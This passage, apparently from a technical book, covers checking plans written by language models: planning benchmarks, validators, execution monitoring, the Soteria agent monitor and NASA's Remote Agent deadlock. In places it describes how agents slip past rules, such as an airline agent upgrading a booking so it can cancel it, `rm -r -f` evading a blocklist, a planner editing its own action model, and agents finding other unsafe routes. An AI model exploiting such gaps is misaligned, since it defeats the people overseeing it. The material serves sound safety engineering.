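| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 26.7% | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% | 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 0% | 30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0% | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 0% | 19.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.8% | 19.8 |

The shortest solutions averaged 25 moves, so even Astra's plans were about a third longer than necessary. On a harder set, where the shortest solutions took 50 or 60 moves, the top three models again solved every puzzle, but Astra averaged 71 extra moves.

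Cheng and Ling found the minimum number of moves by adding up how far each tile was from its final place. One move shifts one tile by one cell, so no solution can have fewer moves than this sum. They used only puzzles that can be solved in exactly that many moves, so no tile ever has to move away from its final place. Puzzles that require such detours could be harder.

A Google DeepMind study, *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026), is more favourable to the models. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on PDDL problems that required digging out certain blocks and stacking them. Gemini found optimal plans for some problems with more than 100 such blocks, while the planner LAMA failed or gave longer plans beyond about 25. However, the planners had only 60 seconds per problem, compared with 30 minutes in the study by Corrêa and colleagues.

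The problems also had a special form that lets the minimum number of steps be calculated with a formula. Each block in the way takes two steps to remove, and each goal block after the first takes two steps to place. If three goal blocks have two, zero and three blocks on top of them, the shortest plan has 2 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 14 steps. By Bohnet and colleagues' own count, Gemini solved about 58% of the problems in this series and only 21% optimally, although they describe its plans as following the minimum closely. When they put two goal blocks in each tower, the success rate stayed about the same, but the share solved optimally fell to 10%.

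Success also varies with the type of puzzle. In *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark of topological puzzles, GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.8% on planning, the highest of the models in the main comparison.

A model that reliably reaches the goal but takes unnecessary steps still leaves a reviewer with steps to question. Extra moves are harmless in a sliding puzzle, but an extra step in the database upgrade might be `copy-out`. Even when the model writes a shortest plan, its answer doesn't prove that no shorter one exists.

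### Agents that act, and tasks with no plan

A complete plan is easier to check than actions taken one at a time. *Testing the Planning Claims* compared the two approaches on 50 tasks, ten of which had no solution. In the first setting, a model wrote a complete plan or declared the task impossible. In the second, it acted through tools, and the episode ended if it tried an action whose preconditions didn't hold. The best results on the solvable tasks were 78% for complete plans and 40% for acting through tools.

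An agent could have read the whole task, planned as in the first setting and then carried out the plan, so acting was not inherently harder. Instead, the agents committed to one step at a time and checked the current state before only 7% of their actions.

In one version, a second call to the same model reviewed every proposed action. Unmet preconditions still ended 66% of the episodes on solvable tasks, compared with 67% without the reviewer, and many more episodes ran out of turns. The reviewer read the same history as the agent and couldn't inspect the state, so it was unlikely to catch what the agent had missed. The paper recommends using a sound validator to block actions with unmet preconditions before they run.

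The models also noticed that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 episodes, and they wrongly called a solvable task impossible in only one of 1,440. If told to upgrade the database while the backup disk was broken, a model like these would probably have proposed a plan anyway.

These results describe GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions, and current models may do much better. The studies of newer models don't settle the matter. For example, every puzzle in Cheng and Ling's test had a solution, so the test didn't measure whether models can recognize when no plan exists. Even if a model usually judged this correctly, a reviewer would have to trust its claim, whereas a certificate can be checked independently.

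### Models that write the planner

A language model can also write a program that plans, which people can read once and use for many tasks. For the database, such a program could apply the first of these rules that fits the current state:

```
if running and old-version:        stop
if stopped and not backed-up:      back-up
if stopped and old-version:        upgrade
otherwise:                         start
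```

A reviewer can see at once that copy-out never appears, which is more than a single plan could show.

*Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) describes LMPlan, in which a language model writes Python programs of this kind. LMPlan uses the action model to list the actions that apply in the current state, and the program has to choose one of them. LMPlan returns a plan only if it reaches the goal, so every plan it returns is valid. It still checks plans, but at every step instead of at the end.

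If the program chooses an action that doesn't apply, LMPlan picks a random one that does. Suppose a faulty program chose stop just after the backup, when the database had already stopped. Four actions apply in that state, including copy-out, so LMPlan would have a one-in-four chance of sending the data out, and any plan it completed after that would still be valid.

LMPlan solved 630 of 900 competition problems by combining such programs with search, while LAMA solved 557. Without search, the programs solved every problem in six domains and none in two others. They can run forever without reaching the goal, and some of their delivery plans were up to 100 times as long as LAMA's, because random steps undid earlier ones.

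*GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) aims for shorter plans. It maintains a population of Python planning programs and repeatedly prompts GPT-4o to combine and improve the best ones. A validator checks the plans each program writes for a few training tasks, and the system keeps the programs whose plans are valid and short. In eight domains, the final programs scored 0.91 on average, where 1 means matching the shortest plan that any tested method found. Fast Downward, a classical planner, scored 0.93 with 30 minutes per task. The generated programs took about half a second per task and cost $1.82 per domain to develop.

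Checking also made the programs better. When Murray and colleagues gave every program the same score regardless of the quality of its plans, the result for a domain about lifts fell from 0.98 to 0.11. Even with checking, their method solved no Sokoban problems, and when they replaced all names with generic ones, GPT-4o produced no working program in any domain. But Chen and colleagues, using different models, got programs that solved every problem in three domains without meaningful names.

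### What a strong planner changes

There is a reasonable case against formal checking. Someone has to write the action model, which may contain mistakes, and a validator that hasn't rejected a plan for months looks unnecessary. A capable model can also consider things the PDDL files omit, as PDDLCoder's critic did with the coloured rings. Requiring a formal check could limit such a model to the few tasks that have an action model.

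Still, high test scores don't show that a particular plan works. If a model's attempts were independent, 960 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%, or about 30 failed plans in 10,000 upgrades. The attempts weren't independent, because each puzzle appeared three times, so the results are weaker evidence than that. Once an action model exists, checking a plan takes almost no computation, so a low failure rate is a weak reason to stop checking.

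The more important reason is trust. A model that can find the four-step plan can also find the five-step plan, and its planning ability doesn't determine which one it will submit. Its training data, its instructions or an attacker's text in a file it reads could affect that choice. A validator with the rule `(always (not (copied-out)))` rejects the five-step plan regardless of why the model submitted it.

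GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, wrote LeanPlan's heuristics and proofs, but Pereira and colleagues didn't count the model's own report of success as evidence. A separate program rebuilt the proofs and the planner from the files it produced, and rejected any files that added axioms or used Lean commands that skip a proof.

As planners improve, plans with unmet preconditions should become rare, so checking only for validity will catch fewer mistakes. But a stronger planner is also more likely to find a route to the goal that the rules should forbid but don't, such as emailing a report with the backup attached. Reviewers could spend the time they save on invalid plans looking for gaps in the constraints and missing effects in the action model.

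### Separating proposals, judgement and action

Kambhampati's group separated proposing plans from checking them because models made so many mistakes. Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) suggests a similar separation for far more capable AI systems. Drexler argues that people need not build advanced AI as a single agent that forms plans and acts on them. Instead, some models can generate proposals, others can criticise them to help people choose, and other systems can carry out the chosen plan within set budgets and under supervision.

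*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (Dalrymple, 2022) gives formal verification a central role. AI systems would help people build a formal model of the world and state which outcomes to avoid. Other AI systems would then look for a strategy, and people would carry it out only after verifying it against the model and those requirements.

Neither proposal depends on PDDL, but the database upgrade can follow the same pattern on a small scale. A language model writes the plan, a validator checks it against the database team's action model and constraints, and the upgrade software runs only accepted plans. The validator is still useful if the model gets better at planning, because its purpose is to avoid having to trust the model.

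However, the checker has to be independent of the planner. If the model that writes the plan can also edit the action model, it can add backed-up to the effects of stop and skip the backup. Using a second copy of the model as the judge may add little, as the results for agents with a reviewer showed. Dalrymple's version also needs a model of the world far larger than six facts, and an error in it could let a harmful strategy pass, just as a missing effect does in the database example.

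## What lies between a plan step and what the machine does?

A validator can approve the step `back-up`, but a server can't run that step directly. An *executive* is the software that turns plan steps into commands, tool calls or motions and monitors their results. The validator checks neither the executive nor the scripts that the executive starts. An executive can fail on a correct plan, as NASA's Remote Agent did when it deadlocked while controlling a spacecraft. A step can also do something different from what the action model describes.

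### Two models of one action

Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014), in *The actor's view of automated planning and acting*, distinguish two kinds of model. A *descriptive model* covers what an action changes and when it is possible, while an *operational model* covers how to carry it out. PDDL's preconditions and effects are descriptive. An operational model of back-up might look like this:

```
back-up:
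    choose a disk with enough free space
    copy the database files to it
    if the connection drops, try again, up to three times
    report success
```

The descriptive model contains only the result, backed-up. The procedure reports success when the copying ends, without opening the copy. If the copy is corrupt, the executive still records backed-up as true and goes on to the upgrade.

In some applications, nearly all the difficulty is in the operational model. Ghallab and colleagues describe the port of Bremen, which handles millions of cars a year. Its overall plan is always the same, and anyone could write it by hand: unload, unpack, store, wait for an order, treat, deliver. But "store" involves registering a car, finding a space and moving the car there, while storage areas fill up and cars get damaged. The port's managers would learn very little from a proof that the six-step plan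 is valid.

Patra, Mason and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models*, argue that it is difficult to verify that the two models agree. They avoid the problem by planning with the operational procedures themselves, so there is no second model to check. They use a formalism that Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2016) presented in *Deliberation with Refinement Methods*. When several procedures could perform a task, their planner simulates them many times with varying outcomes and recommends the one that does best. However, a reviewer gets an estimate from simulated runs instead of a validator's proof, and the estimate depends on the simulator using an accurate failure rate for backups.

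### Working backwards from the goal

When a step fails, or someone changes the database from outside, the executive has to decide whether the rest of the plan will still work. The group that built STRIPS wrote PLANEX1 to do this, and Fikes (1971) describes it in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*. For each point in a plan, PLANEX1 works out which facts the remaining steps need.

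The calculation is now known as *regression*. If the facts in a set F must hold after action a, then the facts that must hold before it are

before(a, F) = pre(a) plus (F minus add(a))

This works only if a doesn't delete anything in F, which is always the case when the calculation starts from the goal of a valid plan. For the four-step plan, the table starts at the end and works back:

| Point in the plan | The next step needs | Later steps or the goal also need | Facts that must hold |
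|---|---|---|---|
| after start | – | running, new-version | running, new-version |
| before start | stopped | new-version | stopped, new-version |
| before upgrade | stopped, backed-up, old-version | stopped | stopped, backed-up, old-version |
| before back-up | stopped | stopped, old-version | stopped, old-version |
| before stop | running | old-version | running, old-version |

Fikes called each set in the last column a *kernel*. Before every action, PLANEX1 tests the kernels from the end of the plan to the beginning. It carries out the step that follows the first kernel it finds true. If the goal already holds, it stops. If no kernel holds, it calls the planner.

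If a usable backup already exists, the kernel before upgrade is true after stop, so PLANEX1 skips back-up. If back-up instead fails and the executive detects the failure, only the kernel before back-up is true, so PLANEX1 runs that step again. The algorithm has no limit on repeats, so it would keep running back-up if the disk were broken.

Suppose the upgrade fails halfway and leaves neither version installed. The state is {stopped, backed-up}, and every kernel requires either old-version or new-version. PLANEX1 would give the planner each kernel as a separate goal, but the five actions can't reach any of them from this state. If the author had included a restore action, which requires stopped and backed-up and adds old-version, one step would reach the kernel before upgrade and the original plan could continue. A reviewer can look for such dead ends before approving a plan by asking which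 actions would repair a half-finished step.

Fikes illustrates all three responses with an imagined run in which a robot pushes three boxes together. The robot bumps into a box missing from its model, adds it and tries the same step again by another route. It then finds that two of the boxes are already side by side, so it skips a push. Finally, it finds a door closed, plans a detour through another room and returns to the last step of the original plan.

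Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, stored plans in a *triangle table*, which has a row for each step and a column for each step that might supply its facts. The entries PLANEX uses are the plan's causal links, and each kernel is a rectangle within the table. Kernels overlap, which saves work. In the upgrade, three of the five kernels contain `stopped`, so if the database is running, a single test rules out all three. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson also replaced the specific objects in a plan with variables, so the robot could repeat a failed step with a different object. An executive for the upgrade could try a second disk in the same way.

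Little and Muise (2026), in *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms*, extend regression to models with *axioms*, rules that derive some facts from others. An axiom might make the database recoverable if it has either a backup or an up-to-date replica, and the upgrade step might require the database to be recoverable. Exact regression would keep both possibilities. Little and Muise's faster version keeps only a sufficient set of facts, such as the backup. If the backup disappears but the replica is fine, the executive may replan unnecessarily, but it won't continue a plan that can't work in the model. In their tests, the faster version cut the number of variables to monitor by up to 70%, and in several domains the executive recovered from unexpected changes more than half the time.

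### Looking before an irreversible step

Regression doesn't detect the corrupt backup because PLANEX1 tests its kernels against its own record of the world. That record lists `backed-up`, so the kernel before `upgrade` appears to hold.

The same problem can arise when a colleague restarts the database after the backup. The executive detects that the database is running and stops it again. But its record still lists backed-up, so it skips the second backup and upgrades without a copy of the latest entries. Changing the action model so that the start action removes backed-up isn't enough, because the colleague's restart was not a step of the plan. The executive has to detect the restart or compare the backup's time with that of the newest entry.

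Executives differ in what they check. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) covers two planners that show this. SIADEX tests each action's preconditions beforehand and its effects afterwards, while O-Plan2 can monitor every action, only selected ones, or just the end of the plan. *GenPlanX. Generation of Plans and Execution* (2025) describes a system that pairs each PDDL action with a Python function to carry it out, uses other functions to test whether the actions worked, and replans if one didn't. Such a test could open the backup file. But GenPlanX doesn't translate what it observes back into PDDL facts, so it has no current state to compare with a kernel.

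Checks take time, so someone has to choose which are worth doing. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (2013) treats this as a decision problem in which outside events can destroy a precondition, each check uses resources, and the benefit of checking depends on what alternatives remain. Suppose one backup in 100 is corrupt, one upgrade in ten ruins the data, and re-entering the records by hand would take 500 hours. Skipping the check then loses 0.01 × 0.1 × 500 = 0.5 hours on average, so a 20-minute trial restore is worth doing. It has to happen after the back-up step and before the upgrade step, while keeping the old version is still possible.

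### Steps that are physically impossible

Suppose a robot has to replace a failed backup disk. The validator accepts the plan because the action model lets the robot pull out any disk it is facing, but a cable hangs across the slot and blocks the arm. In Xu and colleagues' robot trials, nine of the 36 validated block-stacking plans failed because of similar problems with precision and reach.

Ghallab and colleagues propose that a planning system send such questions to specialised programs, such as a motion planner, which searches for a movement that avoids collisions. In *combined task and motion planning*, the system runs the motion planner while it is still choosing its steps. The task planner selects pulling out the disk, and the motion planner searches for a path. If it finds none, the task planner tries another sequence, such as moving the cable first.

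Patra and colleagues describe two systems of this kind. One uses HTN methods, samples possible motions to estimate their cost and feasibility, and stores the results for reuse. The other, Hierarchical Planning in the Now, starts acting once the current state meets the preconditions of the action it is considering, and keeps planning while it acts.

Both designs leave a reviewer with weaker guarantees. A sampling-based motion planner may find no path because it tried too few positions, so its failure doesn't prove that the task is impossible. Hierarchical Planning in the Now can miss solutions unless its actions are reversible. The administrator can undo a stop with a start, but no action in the model undoes an upgrade. A reviewer should therefore ask for the complete plan before the machine takes any step it can't reverse.

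### Effects that nobody declared

Regression ignores facts that the rest of the plan doesn't need. This lets an executive continue despite harmless changes, but it also hides unwanted effects. Suppose the backup program sends a copy of the data to its manufacturer for "diagnostics". Even if the executive detected this and recorded the fact copied-out, the kernel before upgrade would still hold and the plan would continue.

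To catch this, the executive should compare the whole observed state with the predicted one and test the hard constraints after every step, but by then the program has already sent the copy off-site. The administrator can prevent the leak by running the backup program on a machine that can't open outside connections, which works even if the program's description is incomplete.

### Contracts for an agent's tools

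Agents based on language models act through tools such as database queries and booking systems. *Soteria* presents a system of the same name that checks an agent's plan before it starts and each tool call as it happens. Every tool has a *contract*, with a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the result. For example, a payment tool's contract might require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number.

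Other rules cover the order of calls and the data passed between them. For example, an airline agent may cancel a reservation only after a separate call has confirmed that the passenger hasn't already flown any part of it. For the database, a rule could allow an upgrade call only after a successful test of that same database's backup. Such a rule applies to the calls an agent actually made and the answers it received, whereas a PDDL constraint applies to predicted states.

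Soteria's plans can branch. They are *guarded transition systems*, which consist of stages connected by tool calls, with conditions called guards that determine which connection the agent may follow. In one example, the agent looks up a reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked it, and cancels it if the answer is 24 hours or less. Otherwise, it refuses. Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier, which checks three things:

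1. *Contracts*: every tool call meets the tool's precondition.
2. *Progress*: every stage is reachable, and the agent can't get stuck. The guards "24 hours or less" and "more than 24 hours" cover every case. If the second were "more than 48 hours", a booking made 30 hours ago would leave the agent with no permitted step.
3. *Rules*: every path through the plan obeys the rules. To test this, the Dafny version keeps a log of the calls along each path.

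The cancellation plan fails the third check because one path contains a cancellation but no check for flights already flown. The language model then gets an error report and tries again, up to eight times. Soteria rejects plans with loops.

Common procedures become *sub-plans* with their own contracts, much like methods in an HTN library. The verifier checks each sub-plan once and then relies on its contract. In a test on airline tasks, Soteria verified 65 of 68 plans with sub-plans and 38 of 60 without them.

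If no attempt passes every check, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan, so a monitor tests every tool call before it runs. The monitor adds the call to the record of earlier calls and applies the rules. If the call would break a rule, the monitor blocks it and shows the agent the rest of the plan. After each permitted call, it compares the result with the tool's postcondition and aborts the task if they disagree.

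The agent can normally depart from the verified plan as long as it follows the rules. In a stricter mode, it may make only the calls that the plan permits at that point. A reviewer who has approved a particular plan needs to know which mode is in use.

### How well Soteria worked

The researchers tested Soteria on 207 tasks from three benchmarks: 50 about airline bookings, 114 about shop orders and 43 from Toolathlon, which involves files, documents and terminals. They used four models and compared Soteria with an agent without guardrails and three existing safety systems. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. The table lists the success rate of the best alternative first, then Soteria's.

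| Model | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% / 60.0% | 20.2% / 35.1% | 2.3% / 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% / 62.0% | 38.6% / 45.6% | 2.3% / 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% / 70.0% | 31.6% / 56.1% | 4.7% / 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% / 88.0% | 46.5% / 90.4% | 11.6% / 18.6% |

On average, Soteria succeeded 1.7 times as often as the best alternative. It broke no rules in any task, a conformance rate of 100%. No alternative exceeded 93% with any model on any benchmark.

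Part of the gain comes from having a plan. On shop tasks that required a change to an order, Opus without guardrails made the expected kind of change only 57% of the time, and it often passed the customer to a human after finding everything it needed. Soteria's plan specified which change to make. A plan also helps after a blocked call. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a study in which 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes.

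The researchers conclude that safety and usefulness need not conflict, but their Toolathlon results are less encouraging. If rule violations are ignored, Opus completed 30.2% of the tasks without guardrails and 18.6% with Soteria.

The results also depend on the number of attempts at a plan. In a separate test, GPT-5.4-mini did the airline tasks five times, with three retries instead of eight. Soteria again broke no rules and averaged 50.8% success, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec, a monitor that works without a plan, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

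To find out which parts mattered, the researchers added them one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: success, violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success, violations |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 44%, 13 | 32%, 27 |
| Verification added | 46%, 10 | 32%, 24 |
| Sub-plans added | 50%, 12 | 38%, 22 |
| Monitor added | 60%, 0 | 62%, 0 |

Verifying the plan in advance prevented only a few violations, because the agent could still ignore the plan. The monitor prevented the rest. The researchers didn't test the monitor without a plan, so the table doesn't show how much the plan adds once every call is checked.

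### What 100% conformance leaves out

The monitor blocks calls that would break Soteria's rules, and the conformance score counts violations of the same rules. The 100% score therefore shows that the enforcement worked, but not that the rules were correct. A language model drafted the rules from the benchmarks' policies, and the researchers checked them by hand, which took a few hours per benchmark. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The final set contains 98 rules.

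Some of the published rules are looser than the policies they represent. In one test without guardrails, an agent upgraded a reservation to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, then cancelled it. The researchers describe this as a workaround the policy doesn't permit. Soteria would have blocked the cancellation because the agent hadn't checked for flights already flown. But none of the published airline rules forbids the upgrade. An agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again, made the missing check and then cancelled would count as fully compliant.

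Another policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formal rule accepts either amount in either case, so an agent could pay $100 for a delay. A rule against destructive terminal commands matches four spellings, including `rm -rf`, but not `rm -r -f`, which does the same thing.

The rules also cover only what a record of tool calls can reveal. An agent could give a customer false information without breaking any of them, because a message to a customer isn't a tool call.

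Soteria's proofs also assume that each tool fulfils its contract. The monitor can compare the tool's answer with the postcondition, but it can't check whether the answer is true or what else the tool did. If the back-up tool returned "success" after writing a corrupt file and sending a copy to the tool's manufacturer, the record would show a permitted call with an acceptable result.

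## What did NASA's Remote Agent show about verifying an autonomous planner?

In May 1999, Remote Agent became the first artificial intelligence software to control a NASA spacecraft. The program, developed by NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), took control of Deep Space 1, which had launched seven months earlier to test 12 new technologies. Its planner worked without a fault in flight, but within a day its executive, the part that carried out the plans, stopped partway through one because of a mistake in its code. Two years earlier, a separate study had found the same kind of mistake in another part of the executive.

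### Planner, executive and diagnosis

Controllers normally send a spacecraft a detailed list of timed commands. Remote Agent received goals instead, such as working out the spacecraft's position for an hour every day and running its ion engine for up to 12 hours. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, describe its three main components:

- The *planner and scheduler* turned the goals into a plan. To work out its position, the spacecraft had to photograph asteroids, so the planner asked the navigation software which ones to use and added turns to point the camera at them. Generating a plan took 50 to 90 minutes.
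- The *executive* carried out the plan's steps and monitored the conditions they relied on, such as the camera staying on.
- *Livingstone* diagnosed faults by comparing sensor readings with a model of the hardware. If the executive turned on a device but the current sensor showed no current, Livingstone worked out whether the switch or the sensor was more likely to have failed. It then suggested the least costly repair.

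If no repair worked, the executive dropped the rest of the plan, put the spacecraft in a safe waiting state and requested a new plan. Ground controllers could also shut down Remote Agent with a single command.

### Plans with flexible times

A plan for Deep Space 1 consisted of parallel *timelines*, such as one for the engine and one for the direction the spacecraft faced. Each timeline was a series of *tokens*, and a token could be an activity, such as "turning towards an asteroid", or a condition that lasted for some time, such as "pointing at Earth". PDDL instead separates actions from the facts they change.

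Instead of preconditions and effects, the planner's model had rules about which tokens must occur together. Bernard and colleagues give the rules for running the engine:

| When | What the plan must contain |
|---|---|
| Immediately before | the engine on standby |
| Throughout | the spacecraft pointing in a constant direction |
| Throughout | 2,416 watts of power for the engine |
| Immediately after | the engine on standby |

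In the database example, an author could write a similar rule that a backup token must lie entirely within a stopped token.

The plans could also give a range of times for an activity to start or end, and the executive set the exact times as it ran the plan. If a spacecraft turn took longer than expected, later activities could move. A PDDL plan with durations gives each action one start time, so a validator can simulate it once, but a flexible plan permits many timetables, and a reviewer has to know that all of them are safe.

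### Testing the planner

Nobody could review a plan between its generation and execution, so the team had to test the planner in advance. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) distinguishes two ways the planner could fail. The planner could run out of time without finding a plan, or it could produce an incorrect one.

Spacecraft engineers reviewed a list of requirements in English. The testers then expressed these requirements in logic, and a program checked the plans against them. Unlike a validator that relies on the planner's own model, this program could expose a mistake in the model if the mistake led to a plan that broke one of the requirements.

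Choosing what to test was harder, because the planner had billions of possible inputs. The testers described each planning problem with 20 parameters, such as its start time and the length of a turn, and picked a few values for each. One set of test cases covered pairs of these values. In another set, each case changed one value in a problem the planner could already solve, so the cause of any failure was obvious. Running and analysing 289 cases took six work-weeks. The two sets exposed 129 bugs, and the team found another 64 by other means.

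Some problems arose only when three values combined in a particular way. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, describes one that depended on how long the engine took to start, how soon the next photographs were due and how long the first turn lasted. Tests that covered only pairs of values couldn't reliably find it. The testers had also assumed that turns would take at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour. In early 1999, the team kept finding new cases in which the planner couldn't produce a plan in time.

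In March, the project's managers introduced new restrictions, and the team replaced its six-day experiment with a two-day one. This left less slack between activities and made planning harder. The testers didn't have time to redo all the tests, so they concentrated on when a failure might force the planner to start again. Using their knowledge of the model, they identified 25 moments in the 172,800 seconds of the experiment at which the structure of the plan would change, and wrote 88 test cases with start times at, near or between them. They found two more bugs. They also calculated that the planner would fail to find a plan for about 0.5% of start times, and prepared a procedure for this.

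The planner performed faultlessly in flight, which is some evidence that this testing worked. However, Smith and colleagues had no objective measure of how much of the planner's behaviour their tests covered, and they thought gaps probably remained.

### Model checking the executive

The executive ran several tasks at once, which makes software harder to test because the order of the tasks' steps can differ from one run to the next. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and an error may occur in only a few of them.

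*Model checking* can cover them all. The user writes a model of the program with a finite number of states and specifies a property it should have. The model checker starts from the initial state and tries every step that any task could take next, then does the same from each new state. If it finds a run that violates the property, it outputs the steps of that run. If it explores every state without finding one, the property holds for the model. A planner searching for a route to a harmful state does something similar, but with actions instead of program steps.

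Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe how a group at Ames applied a model checker called SPIN to part of the executive in April and May 1997. They studied how tasks protect the conditions they need. A task that needs the camera on, for example, records this in a shared table, which prevents another task from turning the camera off. If the camera goes off anyway, a monitoring task has to notice and interrupt every task that relies on it. The group checked two properties:

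- Every task releases its entries in the table before it ends.
- If a recorded condition fails, every task that relies on it eventually stops.

The code was about 3,000 lines of Lisp, which SPIN can't read. The group rewrote it by hand as a 500-line model with only a few tasks and conditions, to keep the number of states manageable. This took about 12 person-weeks, but SPIN's searches typically covered 3,000 to 200,000 states in 20 seconds or less.

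The study found five errors. One violated the first property, three violated the second, and one made some code run twice unnecessarily. All five were also in the original Lisp program, and its developers thought they would probably not have found them otherwise. But the group hadn't proved that their simplified model preserved every error in the program, so the program might still have contained errors even if SPIN had found none.

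One of the five errors was in the monitoring task, which could miss a change that happened just before it went to sleep. The group suggested a fix.

### The failure in flight

Remote Agent took control on the morning of 17 May 1999. The team made the camera appear to be stuck on, and the planner produced a new plan that allowed for this. The spacecraft then photographed asteroids and started its engine. At about seven the next morning, the team realised that the executive had not turned the engine off as planned. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan, but the rest of Remote Agent was working and the spacecraft was in no danger. The team used low-level commands to collect information from the executive, then ended the experiment with about 70% of its objectives met.

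By late afternoon they had found the cause, a *deadlock*, in which two tasks each wait for the other and neither can continue. Each task was supposed to sleep until it received a signal from the other. To avoid missing signals that arrived while it was busy, a task compared a running count of signals with the count it had last seen. In simplified form, task A did the following, and task B did the same with the roles reversed:

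```
repeat forever:
    if signals-from-B = last-seen:  sleep until B signals
    last-seen := signals-from-B
    signal B
```

Suppose A has seen four signals from B. The deadlock happens if the steps occur in this order:

| Step | Task A | Task B | Signals from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | compares the counts, which are both 4 | – | 4 |
| 2 | – | signals A | 5 |
| 3 | – | has no new signal from A, so it goes to sleep | 5 |
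| 4 | goes to sleep | asleep | 5 |

The signal in step 2 has no effect on A because A is still awake. A then goes to sleep based on an outdated comparison. A and B can each be woken only by the other.

If B had signalled before step 1, A would have compared 5 with 4 and stayed awake. If B had signalled after A went to sleep, the signal would have woken A. The fault therefore appears only when the signal arrives in the short gap between the comparison and the sleep. The fix is to put both steps in a *critical section*, code that other tasks can't interrupt.

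### Finishing the experiment without the fix

The team quickly wrote a patch, and overnight they designed and tested a six-hour experiment to meet the remaining objectives. The managers of Deep Space 1 accepted the new experiment but decided not to send the patch, because they thought the team had not tested it enough and the fault seemed very unlikely to recur within six hours. The team prepared a procedure that would meet most of the objectives even if the fault recurred.

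The decision followed the project's usual approach to changes. Since January, a board of senior team members had reviewed every proposed fix, because any change to the program required new tests. On one of the most realistic test systems, the team could run only ten tests in four weeks. The board rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. It often preferred to keep a known bug and avoid the situations that would trigger it.

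The six-hour experiment ran on Friday, 21 May, and met the remaining objectives. The deadlock didn't recur, but a message about the engine was lost before it reached Remote Agent, so Remote Agent's record of the engine's state no longer matched the real one. The mismatch was harmless. According to Bernard and colleagues, sending such messages repeatedly would have avoided the problem, but the team had considered this beyond the scope of the experiment.

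### Finding the deadlock over a weekend

The Remote Agent team had meanwhile challenged the model-checking group at Ames to find the fault. The group received the executive's code on the Friday, knowing only that the error involved communication between a planner process and an executive process. They gave themselves until Monday, when the Remote Agent team would return.

Some of the group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday they gave these lines to the others without saying what they suspected. The others wrote a small model of the code in Java and used a tool called Java PathFinder to translate it into SPIN's language. On Sunday morning, SPIN found the deadlock.

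The model checker was only partly responsible for finding the deadlock. Members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997, which helped them decide what to model. Writing the model took about two hours instead of weeks because there was so little code to consider. SPIN then confirmed their suspicion by producing a run that ended in deadlock.

The model still needed simplifying because the count of signals can grow without limit, which would give the model infinitely many states. The group made the count return to 0 after 2, but they hadn't proved that this preserved every error. They later built a tool that replaces the counts with facts about them, such as whether two counts are equal. It uses automated logic to ensure that the simplified program can do everything the original can. The simplified program may also do things the original can't, so the model checker can raise false alarms.

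### Why nobody caught it earlier

The team had run Remote Agent for more than 300 hours on JPL's flight system testbed without hitting the deadlock. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) reports about 3,000 runs on the ground. The testers didn't control when the computer switched between tasks, which depends on the operating system and on what else is running. These conditions were different on the spacecraft, so the ground runs weren't a random sample of flight conditions. If they had been, they would have suggested a failure rate below about 0.1%.

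Bernard and colleagues explain that the team focused its tests on the models of the spacecraft and tested the general-purpose software that used them mostly as a side effect. Each scenario could show whether the models led to sensible behaviour, but it exercised only one ordering of the executive's tasks.

Developers wrote the faulty code after the 1997 study had ended, so the study didn't prevent the failure. Havelund and colleagues add that they had set out to evaluate model checking as a technology, and had neither the assignment nor the resources to verify the whole executive. The similarity between the two errors suggests that reviewers should check any new code for known mistakes, even if developers have already fixed the original ones.

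Checking the plan would not have caught this fault, because the fault was in how the executive's tasks waited for each other. The database upgrade could fail in the same way if the executive misses the signal that the backup has finished. It will then never send the upgrade command, and the database will stay offline even though the plan is valid. Model checking the executive could have ruled out the deadlock, but it wouldn't have shown whether the planner's rules for turning the spacecraft or running its engine were right.

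Bernard and colleagues recommend formal verification for the planner's search program, the executive and Livingstone's reasoning program. These stay the same from one mission to the next, so several missions could share the work of verifying them. The spacecraft models change with each mission, so each mission would have to test its own.

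## Can the same models reveal what an agent is trying to achieve?

Every check so far starts from a stated goal. But an administrator may have only a log of actions, such as "stop, back-up, copy-out", and want to know what the agent is trying to do. *Goal recognition* is the task of ranking a list of candidate goals, given an action model, an initial state and the observed actions. If causal links show that copy-out contributes nothing to the upgrade, goal recognition can help identify which other goal it might serve.

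### From plan libraries to planners

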